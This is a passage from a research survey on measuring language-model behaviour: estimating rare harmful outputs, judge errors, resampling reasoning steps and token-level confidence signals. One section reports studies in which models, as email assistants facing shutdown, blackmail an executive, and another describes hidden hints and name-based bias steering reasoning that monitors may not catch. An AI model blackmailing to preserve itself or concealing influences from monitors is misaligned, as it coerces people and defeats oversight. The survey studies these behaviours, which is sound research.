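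The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling also showed a large difference between wordings. With 100 responses per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original questions and 61% of their worst rewordings. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a topic.

Angell and colleagues also used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. They split the rewordings at random, so most questions would have had versions in both groups. This makes the test easier than predicting the response to new questions.

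In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how rare certain behaviors are across inputs, without access to a model's weights or probabilities. They looked at two failures, responses of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition, in ten open-weight models. They also tested response length in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They built 40-token prompts from a language model's embeddings so that they could sample exactly from the input distribution. These prompts are strings of tokens that a user would not normally write.

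Their method reaches the rare event in stages. For Qwen3-14B, with prompts built from its own embeddings, it worked as follows:

1. Of the first 1,000 prompts, the top tenth produced responses of at least 440 tokens.
2. The program varied those prompts to get 1,000 that all passed this mark. The top tenth of their responses had at least 645 tokens.
3. It repeated the process from there, and 33.1% of the resulting responses reached 20,000 tokens.

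The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 0.33%, from 2,800 responses. Sampling 2,800 responses directly would have produced about nine cases, so an event this common hardly needs a special method. The method helps more for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, where the estimate is 0.034%. In four other comparisons, the average of five runs agreed with direct sampling, but the study did not check estimates of much smaller probabilities.

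On the same prompts, the rate of overlong responses in the ten open-weight models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The choice of prompts mattered about as much. Nemotron Nano 9B produced overlong responses to 54.5% of prompts built from its own embeddings but to 0.93% of those built from a small Qwen model's embeddings. Across the models, switching the embeddings raised or lowered estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so that estimate partly reflects the filter. Eshra and colleagues advise against reading these figures as rates in actual use. The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

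### Errors in labelling harm

Estimating the rate of harmful responses also requires a human or automated judge to identify them. When harmful responses are rare, even a very accurate judge can be wrong about most of the responses it flags. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches every harmful response but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is then about 11 in 10,000, and about 10 of every 11 flagged responses are harmless. Extra samples and importance sampling don't correct this error, because they only give a more precise estimate of how often the judge flags a response.

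Repeated sampling is especially vulnerable to judge errors. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless responses for 63% of questions, close to the figure for Qwen2.5-7B in Angell and colleagues' test. But the same judge found harm for only 17.9% of questions with Olmo-3-7B. If its errors were spread evenly over questions, it wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of Olmo's responses. At that rate, errors could account for no more than 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge may make more mistakes on some models' refusals than on others', so having people read a sample of the flagged responses would be a better check than this comparison.

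Judges also miss harm. Angell and colleagues note that a capable, misaligned model could produce harmful responses that the judge fails to recognise. Their method would underestimate the risk in that case, however many samples it used. Eshra and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring length and repetition, which a program can do exactly. Most of Yang and colleagues' events only required checking for a token. Dangerous advice is harder to define by such rules. For example, the keyword test that Jones and colleagues used would also count a response that mentions the keyword only to warn against it.

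## Resampling experiments on individual reasoning steps

To test whether an answer depends on a reasoning step, researchers change the step and let the model finish the response many times. Each completion is called a rollout. In the earliest of these experiments, researchers cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it.

### Truncated and corrupted reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences. In the truncation test, they cut each chain after every sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. In the mistake test, they replaced one sentence with a wrong version and let the model write the rest. In one example, the question required taking 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When they changed the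 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The scores in this table are roughly the share of cuts or mistakes that changed the answer, averaged over positions in the chain.

| Questions | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
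| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On easy science questions, the model gave nearly the same answers with or without its reasoning. On algebra questions, the reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers. But reasoning can change answers without improving them. LogiQA had the second-highest scores for dependence on reasoning among the eight tasks, yet reasoning raised its accuracy by only one point.

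Inserting mistakes changed more answers than truncation did in every set. Part of this difference may come from the regeneration, because a newly sampled ending can change the answer even without an inserted mistake.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole chain with a row of dots, which gave the model extra computation but no content, and accuracy did not improve. Rewording the chain made little difference, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact phrasing. On most tasks, larger models relied less on what they had written. (Other researchers have trained models on corrupted reasoning, which is a different kind of test.)

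In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to recent reasoning models, measuring the probability of the answer at the end of each step. This probability often jumped to a high, stable value in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. They detected this point with a probe of the model's activations, and stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

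Truncation shows only what a model can answer immediately. A sentence such as "Let me convert this to decimal first" doesn't supply an answer, so truncation doesn't measure its contribution, even if the model would have failed without it. Resampling avoids this problem because the model can carry out the plan before it answers.

### Forking paths

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that change the outcome of a response. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and seven common test tasks, and proceeded in three steps:

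1. Generate one response and record the most likely alternatives to each of its tokens.
2. Insert each sufficiently likely alternative in turn, and let the model finish the response many times.
3. Extract the final answers and combine them, weighted by the probabilities of the inserted tokens, into a distribution of answers for each position.

A statistical test then checks for positions where this distribution changes abruptly. In a response to one factual question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the distribution collapsed to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. The response then gave this answer with high confidence, so an observer could not have detected the earlier uncertainty from the probabilities of its last few tokens.

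Some of these forks are easy to understand. If a model writes that the current year is 2021 instead of 2024, it will name a different British monarch. But Bigelow and colleagues also found forks at punctuation marks, at spaces and at a choice between "that" and "who". They tried only fairly likely alternatives, so their results, like those for chain-of-thought decoding, don't cover very unlikely tokens.

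### The potential of a partial chain

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang et al., 2026) defines the potential of a partial chain of thought as the probability that the model will reach the correct answer continuing from that text. The paper estimates this probability as the share of sampled continuations that reach that answer.

Suppose 20 of 100 rollouts started just before a sentence are correct, and 80 of 100 started just after it are correct. The potential rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the sentence provides log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits of pointwise information about success. ("Pointwise" means for this one sentence, whereas mutual information is an average over everything the model might have written.) The standard error of each estimate is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, so the rise is clearly real. A rise from 0.01 to 0.04 would also be 2 bits, but 100 rollouts would be too few to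 detect it reliably.

The size of such a change is limited by how probable the step was. Let f be the potential before a step, f′ the potential after it and p the probability that the model writes the step. Writing the step and then succeeding is one of the ways to succeed, so f is at least p × f′. It follows that

log₂(f′/f) ≤ −log₂ p.

A step therefore cannot provide more information about success than its own surprisal. The sentence in the example must have had a probability of at most a quarter. The same argument applied to failure limits how far a step can lower the potential. A step with a probability of 99% can change the potential by at most one percentage point in either direction.

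The exact wording of a long sentence is nearly always improbable, so this limit is more useful for single tokens, or for an idea that the model could express in many ways. Predictable steps can also be necessary. As Bachmann and colleagues point out, a long multiplication that the model always gets right leaves the potential unchanged, but the model may still need the result.

### Insights, tangents and lucky guesses

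Bachmann and colleagues divided chains of thought into 20 chunks and estimated the potential after each one with 128 rollouts. The table shows how many correct responses to AIME 2024 problems had certain features, leaving out problems that a model always solved. An insight is a rise of more than 40 percentage points within one chunk, not counting the last two. A tangent is a total drop of at least 30 points. A response has a late spike if its potential was below 5% just before the last chunk. It is steady if its potential never fell by more than 10 points from one chunk to the next.

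| Model | Insight | Late spike | Tangent | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 20% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 14% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 6% | 33% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 5% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 10% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 0% | 18% | 36% |

Sudden progress is therefore common. Some of it makes sense to a human reader, as when Qwen2.5-7B found a set of exponents by writing 2024 in binary. In other cases, it comes at a surprising step. In a problem about a walk with a coffee stop, a small Qwen model solved two equations to find the walking speed, which raised the potential only slightly. The potential rose more when the model used that speed to find the length of the stop, which looks much easier. Another response improved sharply at the word "corresponding", perhaps because it led the model to state its results instead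 of calculating further.

Late spikes usually come from guesses. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, answered "80" after a long chain of thought that never led to it. Such guesses also inflate pass@k, the main measure in the dispute about RLVR.

The "steady" column makes the reasoning look more erratic than it is. If the true potential stayed at 50% throughout, sampling noise alone would produce a drop of more than 10 points somewhere in about two-thirds of responses. The tangents and insights are much larger changes, so noise can hardly explain them.

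Bachmann and colleagues also prove that, among responses that end correctly, the average potential never falls from one token to the next. Suppose the potential is 0.5, and the next token is equally likely to raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. The average over all responses stays at 0.5. But in 80% of the responses that end correctly, the token raises the potential, so their average rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Among responses that end incorrectly, the average falls to 0.32.

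The researchers interpret the theorem as a sign that a chain of thought accumulates evidence. But the rise comes from selecting the successful responses, and would occur in any text that can end well or badly. The theorem also allows drops in individual responses. In the example, one correct response in five contains the worse token.

The experiments in which one model received part of another's reasoning are better evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. When Qwen3-0.6B received the first 20% of a chain of thought by Qwen3-32B, its accuracy on AIME 2025 improved markedly. It also benefited from reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, though less. The text must therefore have contained something that a different model could use.

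### Cliff tokens

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, measured the potential after every token with 64 rollouts each. They call a token a cliff if the potential falls by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error, which in practice requires a drop of at least 18 to 24 points. For example, the potential collapsed when Llama-3.1-8B wrote a 7 instead of a 3 while factorising 1,092, giving 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13.

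The researchers analysed one response from each of seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to each of 230 mathematics problems. They found 709 cliffs in 358 of the 1,610 responses. Almost a third of these 358 still reached the correct answer. In one, the potential fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. Neither cliff was at the arithmetic error.

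To test whether cliffs cause failure, Ko and colleagues took incorrect responses and sampled new endings from just before and just after the first cliff. On grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 60% of the time from before the cliff and 23% of the time from after it. In every setting with cliffs, every problem had at least one correct answer among 64 attempts from before the cliff. That result was almost guaranteed, because a token counts as a cliff only if at least 18% of the earlier rollouts succeeded.

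The next table shows how probable the models found these tokens. "Near-certain" means a probability above 99%.

| Kind of token | Qwen3-8B, cliffs | Qwen3-8B, all tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, cliffs | Llama-3.1-8B, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice, near-certain | 47.9% | 69.1% | 22.0% | 66.8% |
| Top choice, less certain | 34.4% | 27.8% | 25.2% | 28.3% |
| Not the top choice | 17.7% | 3.1% | 52.8% | 4.8% |

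Tokens that were not the model's top choice are overrepresented among cliffs, about sixfold in Qwen3-8B and elevenfold in Llama-3.1-8B. Most are harmless, but such a token is far more likely than a typical one to spoil a solution.

The cliffs at near-certain tokens, however, cannot be real. A token with a probability above 99% can lower the potential by at most one percentage point, so a measured drop of 18 points or more must be due to sampling noise or an artefact of the rollouts. Across the seven models, 207 of the 709 cliffs are at such tokens. Noise is a plausible cause because the researchers tested so many positions. Where the true potential stays at 50%, their criterion would flag about three tokens in every thousand by chance. If false alarms are as common at other tokens as at near-certain ones, about 290 of the 709 cliffs, or two in five, are false.

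The problem is worse for some models than for others. When Ko and colleagues sampled new rollouts around each response's first cliff, the potential fell by an average of about 26 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only about 8 for Qwen3-8B. This casts doubt on their conclusion that failures in larger models come less from unlucky draws and more from near-certain choices, because larger models may have fewer real cliffs among the false ones. False cliffs could also explain why training models to avoid cliff tokens helped least when those tokens were near-certain, although the researchers attribute this to the difficulty of changing such high probabilities.

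More rollouts would reduce the noise, but they take a lot of compute. Running N rollouts from each of T tokens generates about NT²/2 tokens, because on average half the response is left to generate. For a 2,000-token response with 100 rollouts per token, that is 200 million tokens. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours for their 1,610 responses. *Forking Fast* (2026) is about estimating such changes more efficiently. Another solution is to test sentences instead of tokens, which reduces the total to about 7 million tokens if the same response has 70 sentences.

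### Thought anchors

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied sentences in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers sampled 100 rollouts from each sentence.

Their main measure, counterfactual importance, is the KL divergence between the distribution of final answers when the model keeps a sentence and the distribution when it writes something else in its place. The measure excludes replacements that mean nearly the same as the original.

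This filter can make a large difference. Suppose a response succeeds 80% of the time with a certain sentence. Of 100 replacements, 80 express the same idea and lead to the same success rate, while the other 20 express different ideas and lead to success only 20% of the time. Replacing the sentence lowers the success rate from 80% to 68% if all the rollouts count, but to 20% if only those with different ideas count. Counterfactual importance can therefore reveal that an answer depends on a predictable step when the change in potential would not. But the estimate of counterfactual importance uses only 20 of the 100 rollouts.

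The sentences with the highest counterfactual importance were those that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier"). Recalled facts and calculations scored lower. When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. This is probably because a plan largely determines which calculations follow, but the model still has to do them to get an answer.

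In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model initially reasoned toward 20, since each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19 because the leading digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three. In its 13th sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal, and the share of correct rollouts rose sharply. It later reached the right answer and worked out why 20 was wrong. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal the importance of the 13th sentence at all.

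Bogdan and colleagues also measured the effect of one sentence on another. One method uses the same rollouts to compare how often a later idea appears when the model keeps the earlier sentence and when it writes a different one. A second method prevents all later tokens from attending to the earlier sentence and measures how much their probabilities change. In the binary-digit problem, the second method linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 with a much later sentence that explained the error.

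Attention patterns provide a third source of evidence. A model has many attention heads, components that each draw on earlier text differently. Some, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, most often plans, doubts and checks. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random ones.

The measures are only weakly correlated. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads correlated at 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the rollouts. The two sentence-to-sentence methods correlated at 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Sampling noise lowers these figures, and the methods partly measure different things. The attention scores also depend on where a sentence occurs, and blocking attention puts the model in a state that did not occur in training.

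The type of sentence is also a limited guide to its importance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance by how much it raises the probability of the final answer, and finds that steps with a clear effect are fairly rare. Two sentences can both look like routine self-checks without being equally important. Models trained to find the important steps from the text did reasonably well on incorrect responses but poorly on correct ones. (Probes of a model's activations are another way to predict importance.)

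### When a removed idea returns

When a sentence is removed, the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports no clear results from interventions on a single important step and attributes this to redundancy, since the model could still work out the correct answer from the other steps.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resample repeatedly because the content of a replaced sentence can reappear later in the reasoning. After replacing a sentence, they search the new continuation for one with a similar meaning and, if they find one, resample from there. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives. To measure how the outcome changes when the content never returns, they use only the rollouts in which neither the replacement nor any later sentence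 resembles the original.

They applied this to a scenario in which a model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that it will be wiped at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling. Their absence barely changed the outcome, with a KL divergence between 0.001 and 0.003. For a blackmail rate near 50%, that would be a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to threaten the executive with exposure, had a larger effect.

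The larger effect of planning is partly an artifact of the method, which compares rollouts by their later text. A response that never mentions a plan for blackmail will rarely end in blackmail, whatever the reason. This bias would tend to exaggerate effects, so it does not explain the small effect of self-preservation.

A small effect of these sentences also doesn't mean that the model lacks a tendency towards self-preservation. The shutdown announcement is still in the prompt for every rollout, and the model could respond to it without commenting on it. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding and do not treat it as definitive evidence about the models' motives.

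### Handwritten and resampled edits

In Lanham and colleagues' mistake test, another model wrote the inserted sentence. Macar and colleagues tested whether such edits accurately measure the influence of reasoning. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different response. For comparison, they also resampled the reasoning from the chosen point and kept new sentences that expressed the intended meaning.

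The inserted sentences had small and inconsistent effects on how often the model chose blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour.

The difference was smaller in the text immediately after the edit. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the inserted sentences, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. But it changed its plan about equally often, after 62–65% of inserted sentences and 67% of resampled ones. Many of the changes after an inserted sentence evidently did not last or did not lead away from blackmail.

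In a typical failure, the model ignored the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" and kept discussing the executive's keycard. A model that ignores an out-of-place remark may still respond to doubts that arise from its own reasoning, so corruption tests can underestimate how much a model depends on its chain of thought.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of a sentence's source, because a resampled doubt can be more specific to the situation than a stock phrase. Unlike handwritten edits, resampling can only test alternatives that the model produces often enough to sample.

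### Influence without a truthful account

Resampling measures how the written text affects what the model writes next, not whether the text accurately describes the model's computation. A model can state a false reason that still steers what it writes afterwards, or accurately report a plan that it would have followed even without writing it down. Lanham and colleagues similarly note that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still accurately describe how the model reached it.

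Some measures of "faithfulness" test only whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses one that counts a chain of thought as faithful if replacing it with three dots changes the answer. A chain that misleads the model could pass this test, because the model might answer differently without it.

Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a false hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." For each of 40 questions, they selected a chain of thought that led the model to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of that chain of thought into a prompt that contained the question but no hint, and sampled 100 continuations from the model.

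The more of the chain Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The text was therefore a cause of the answer, even though it did not mention the hint that had shaped it. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. They call the effect "nudged reasoning", in which hidden information biases many small choices about which facts to recall or whether to reconsider, so a monitor that searches for one false statement may not find any.

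They found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. The CVs were identical except for names that suggested a different ethnicity and gender. Reasoning of this kind almost never mentions ethnicity or gender as a factor. But sentences found by resampling to favour an interview tended to be more common for one group of applicants than for the other (correlation 0.25). In a separate statistical analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. A reader would be unlikely to notice the bias in a single chain of thought, because each sentence could be a reasonable comment on the CV.

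## Token measurements that correlate with correct reasoning

Some measures take much less computation than resampling because they need only a finished response and the numbers the model computed while writing it. They score each token or sentence, for example by its probability, and researchers check whether the scores correlate with correct answers. A correlation doesn't show that the answer depends on the high-scoring text, so the most useful studies also remove that text and compare the effect with that of removing random text.

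### Mutual-information peaks

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, looked for the points in a response where the model's hidden state is most closely related to the correct answer. They tested six reasoning models, including distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1, on competition mathematics:

1. The model writes a response, and a program records the final hidden state at every token.
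2. The program feeds the reference solution to the same model and records its hidden state too.
3. It estimates the mutual information between each hidden state in the response and that of the solution.
4. A token is a peak if its score is above the response's third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, a standard rule for outliers.

Between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens were peaks, depending on the model. Common words at the peaks included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore", which the researchers call "thinking tokens". The reasoning models had higher peaks than the models they were built from, although the difference was tiny for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

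Some of these peaks may be noise. Normally distributed noise would cross the threshold at 0.35% of positions, not far below the 0.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The analysis also probably covered only the first 512 tokens of each response, because the analysed responses averaged close to 512 tokens for every model and exactly 512 for one. If so, the peaks come mostly from the openings of responses, since reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on such problems. Words like "Okay" and "So" are common in openings anyway.

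Qian and colleagues also prove two bounds on the error rate p. If H is the entropy of the correct answer in bits, I is the information about it in all the hidden states together, and N is the number of possible answers, then

(H − I − h(p)) / log₂(N − 1) ≤ p ≤ (H − I) / 2,

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. For example, if there are 1,000 equally likely answers and the hidden states contain 9 bits about the right one, the error rate is between 6% and 48%.

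The proof of the upper bound assumes an ideal predictor that always picks the most probable answer given the hidden states, but a real model may fail to use information that its hidden states contain. The bounds also don't explain why peaks should matter. A mathematics question determines its answer, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost never lead to the same final hidden state. In exact arithmetic, that state therefore contains all the information about the answer before the model generates any tokens, and reasoning can only make the information easier to use.

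### How reliable the peaks are

Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of dimensions. One common approach is to train a neural network, called a critic, to estimate it. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi, 2026) reports that the variance of such estimates grows at least exponentially with the true value. In the paper's tests on protein language models, a critic given the direction of the signal recovered 93–99% of a known amount of information, but critics that weren't given the direction failed.

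Qian and colleagues instead used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether cases that are similar in one variable are also similar in the other. The similarity of two vectors at distance d is exp(−d²/2σ²), which depends strongly on the bandwidth σ that the researcher chooses. Qian and colleagues searched values of σ from 50 to 400. At a distance of 300, the similarity is 0.00000002 if σ is 50 and 0.75 if σ is 400.

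HSIC measures dependence, but it is not mutual information in bits, so it can't serve as the I in the error bounds. The paper's formula can't give a value above 1, yet the reported averages for Qwen-based models reach 4.0, so the code must compute something else. Mutual information describes how two things vary together over many cases, but the reference solution is fixed within one response, so a curve for a single response is better read as a similarity score.

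In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) repeated the measurement on three of the distilled R1 models, with 200 problems in each of four subjects. The table gives the share of problems for which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had at least one peak.

| Subject | σ = 10 | σ = 25 | σ = 50 | σ = 100 | σ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52% | 52% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 94% |
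| Code | 89.5% | 91% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Logic | 41.5% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 60.5% |
| Common sense | 46.5% | 9.5% | 4% | 22% | 88% |

In mathematics and code, the bandwidth also changed which tokens were peaks, so the link between peaks and thinking words depends partly on this setting. At a bandwidth of 25 or less, most peaks were punctuation and spaces, while at 100 or more, words such as "So" and "Let" were prominent.

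To check whether the peaks were noise, Yauw and colleagues sampled three responses to each mathematics problem and compared their peak tokens. Among problems with peaks, the share of peak tokens common to all three responses was 0.28 and 0.23 for the two Qwen models and 0.09 for the Llama model. The most stable peak in each model was its usual opening token ("First", "Okay" or a line break). Low overlap alone doesn't make the peaks meaningless, because different responses use different words. But no model's overlap reliably predicted whether all three of its answers were correct.

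Yauw and colleagues conclude that problems a model genuinely solves have fewer peaks than those it solves by luck. However, they count a problem as "genuine" only if the model's three responses share a peak, and as "lucky" if the model solves it without any peaks. For the larger Qwen model, at least 94 of the 120 "lucky" problems had no peaks in any response, so the "genuine" problems must usually have had more peaks.

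### Blocking the thinking words

To test whether thinking tokens matter, Qian and colleagues set the probabilities of some of them to zero while the model wrote. Accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell significantly, but blocking the same number of random other tokens had little effect. This control is weak because the model would hardly ever use most of its large vocabulary in a mathematics problem. The list of thinking tokens also includes everyday words such as "I", "If" and "To". The models sometimes wrote a variant of a blocked word, such as "But wait" instead of "Wait". Blocking more words occasionally raised accuracy.

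*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared common words with one another in three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. R1-32B was trained on about 800,000 reasoning examples and s1.1-32B on about 1,000, while QwQ-32B had more extensive training of undisclosed size. The study recorded the probabilities of words at the start of each paragraph and averaged them over correct and incorrect responses. A dash marks a word that the study doesn't list for that model.

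| Word | R1-32B, correct | R1-32B, incorrect | QwQ-32B, correct | QwQ-32B, incorrect | s1.1-32B, correct | s1.1-32B, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therefore | 4.1% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Alternatively | 3.7% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 18.4% |
| Wait | 15.4% | 25.8% | – | – | 8.2% | 10.5% |

"Wait" and "Alternatively" are thus signs of an incorrect response, but blocking such words did not generally improve accuracy. The next table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks when Hwang and colleagues blocked each model's five words most associated with correct responses, the five most associated with incorrect ones, or all ten.

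| Words blocked | R1-32B | QwQ-32B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| Associated with correct responses | 80.2% | 73.2% | 74.9% |
| Associated with incorrect responses | 77.3% | 70.1% | 71.2% |
| All ten | 78.5% | 68.0% | 70.9% |

In the two models with more training, blocking the words that mark failure hurt performance more than blocking the words that mark success. Only R1-32B's result bears on "wait", because QwQ-32B's five words did not include it. They did include "The", which is hard to write without.

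### Why a helpful word can mark failure

A word can improve a model's chances and still be more common in wrong answers, because models use it more on hard problems. Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard problems, and "wait" raises its success rate on both:

| Problems | Without "wait" | With "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 correct (90%) | 19 of 20 correct (95%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 correct (20%) | 32 of 80 correct (40%) |
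| All | 76 of 100 correct (76%) | 51 of 100 correct (51%) |

The same thing can happen on a single problem if the model writes "wait" after a mistake. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of success, an arithmetic mistake lowers it to 20%, and writing "wait" raises it to 50%. Responses with "wait" are then correct less often than responses without the mistake, even though the word more than doubled the chance of success when it appeared.

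The causal tests fit this account. In the resampling experiments, sentences that reversed an earlier step were among the most important. But accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait" into a model's reasoning. The word seems to help mainly when there is a mistake to correct.

It is less clear how much of the correlation comes from difficulty, because Hwang and colleagues pooled 230 problems from three benchmarks that differ widely in difficulty. In one experiment that held difficulty fixed, they sampled 32 responses to each of 30 AIME problems and discarded the 20% with the least favourable word probabilities before taking a majority vote. QwQ-32B solved two more problems this way than with an ordinary majority vote, s1.1-32B solved one more, and R1-32B solved the same number. Within a single problem, word probabilities therefore seem to be a weak indicator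 of which responses are right, although discarding 20% of the votes will rarely change the majority.

Hwang and colleagues also looked at where "wait" appears. In correct responses, the probability of the right answer usually jumped at one point, as in Scalena and colleagues' truncation tests. Before this jump, s1.1-32B wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as R1-32B. But a "wait" before the jump was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in that probability in R1-32B as in s1.1-32B. Training on a thousand examples, as was done for s1.1-32B, may be enough to teach a model to write "wait" but not when to write it.

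### Low-probability tokens as a confidence signal

Unlikely tokens can also help predict whether a whole response is correct. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses per problem from nine open models on six benchmarks. They define a response's confidence as the average probability of its least likely 10% of tokens. Because this threshold is relative, every 1,000-token response has 100 "low-probability" tokens, some of which may be fairly likely if the response is very confident.

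The measurement uses only these tokens because most of the others are nearly certain in any response. Suppose 90% of the tokens in two responses have a probability close to 1, and the rest average 0.5 in one response and 0.4 in the other. The overall averages are 0.95 and 0.94, which are hard to tell apart.

The researchers tried cutoffs from 5% to 40%. Cutoffs of 5–15% separated correct from incorrect responses best, and at 10% the average gap between the two groups was 1.5 standard deviations. If both groups were normally distributed, a gap of that size would let an observer pick the correct response from a random pair of one correct and one incorrect response about 86% of the time.

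However, that average ignores the direction of the gap, which was reversed for some models. For example, Qwen2.5-Math was more confident on average in its wrong answers than in its right ones on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. The comparison also pools responses to different problems, so low confidence may partly indicate a hard problem. The comparison of "wait" in right and wrong responses has the same weakness.

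Pathak and colleagues sort the most frequent low-probability tokens into two groups. Some, such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", are largely interchangeable, and their low probability only means that the model had several good ways to continue. Others, such as "messed", "confuse" and "misunderstood", express doubt. A confidence score that averages over both groups will penalise a response for harmless variety in wording.

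Repetition can also inflate the score. Suppose the least likely 100 tokens of a 1,000-token response average 0.4, and the next 100 average 0.9. If the model then repeats itself for another 1,000 tokens, all nearly certain, the least likely 10% covers 200 tokens and the score rises from 0.4 to 0.65. This problem appeared in Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning. When another language model graded the quality of its reasoning, the most confident half of its responses averaged 81.5 out of 100, but the most confident tenth averaged only 69.7, and many of that tenth solved the problem and then repeated themselves. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average quality rose from 85.7 in the most confident half to 88.5 in the most confident tenth.

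Focusing on the tail makes little difference when comparing models. Using the average log-probability of all tokens instead ranked the nine models almost identically on reasoning quality (rank correlation 0.983). This is unsurprising because unlikely tokens dominate that average too. A token with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 nats of surprisal, compared with 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%.

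### Pruning steps by entropy

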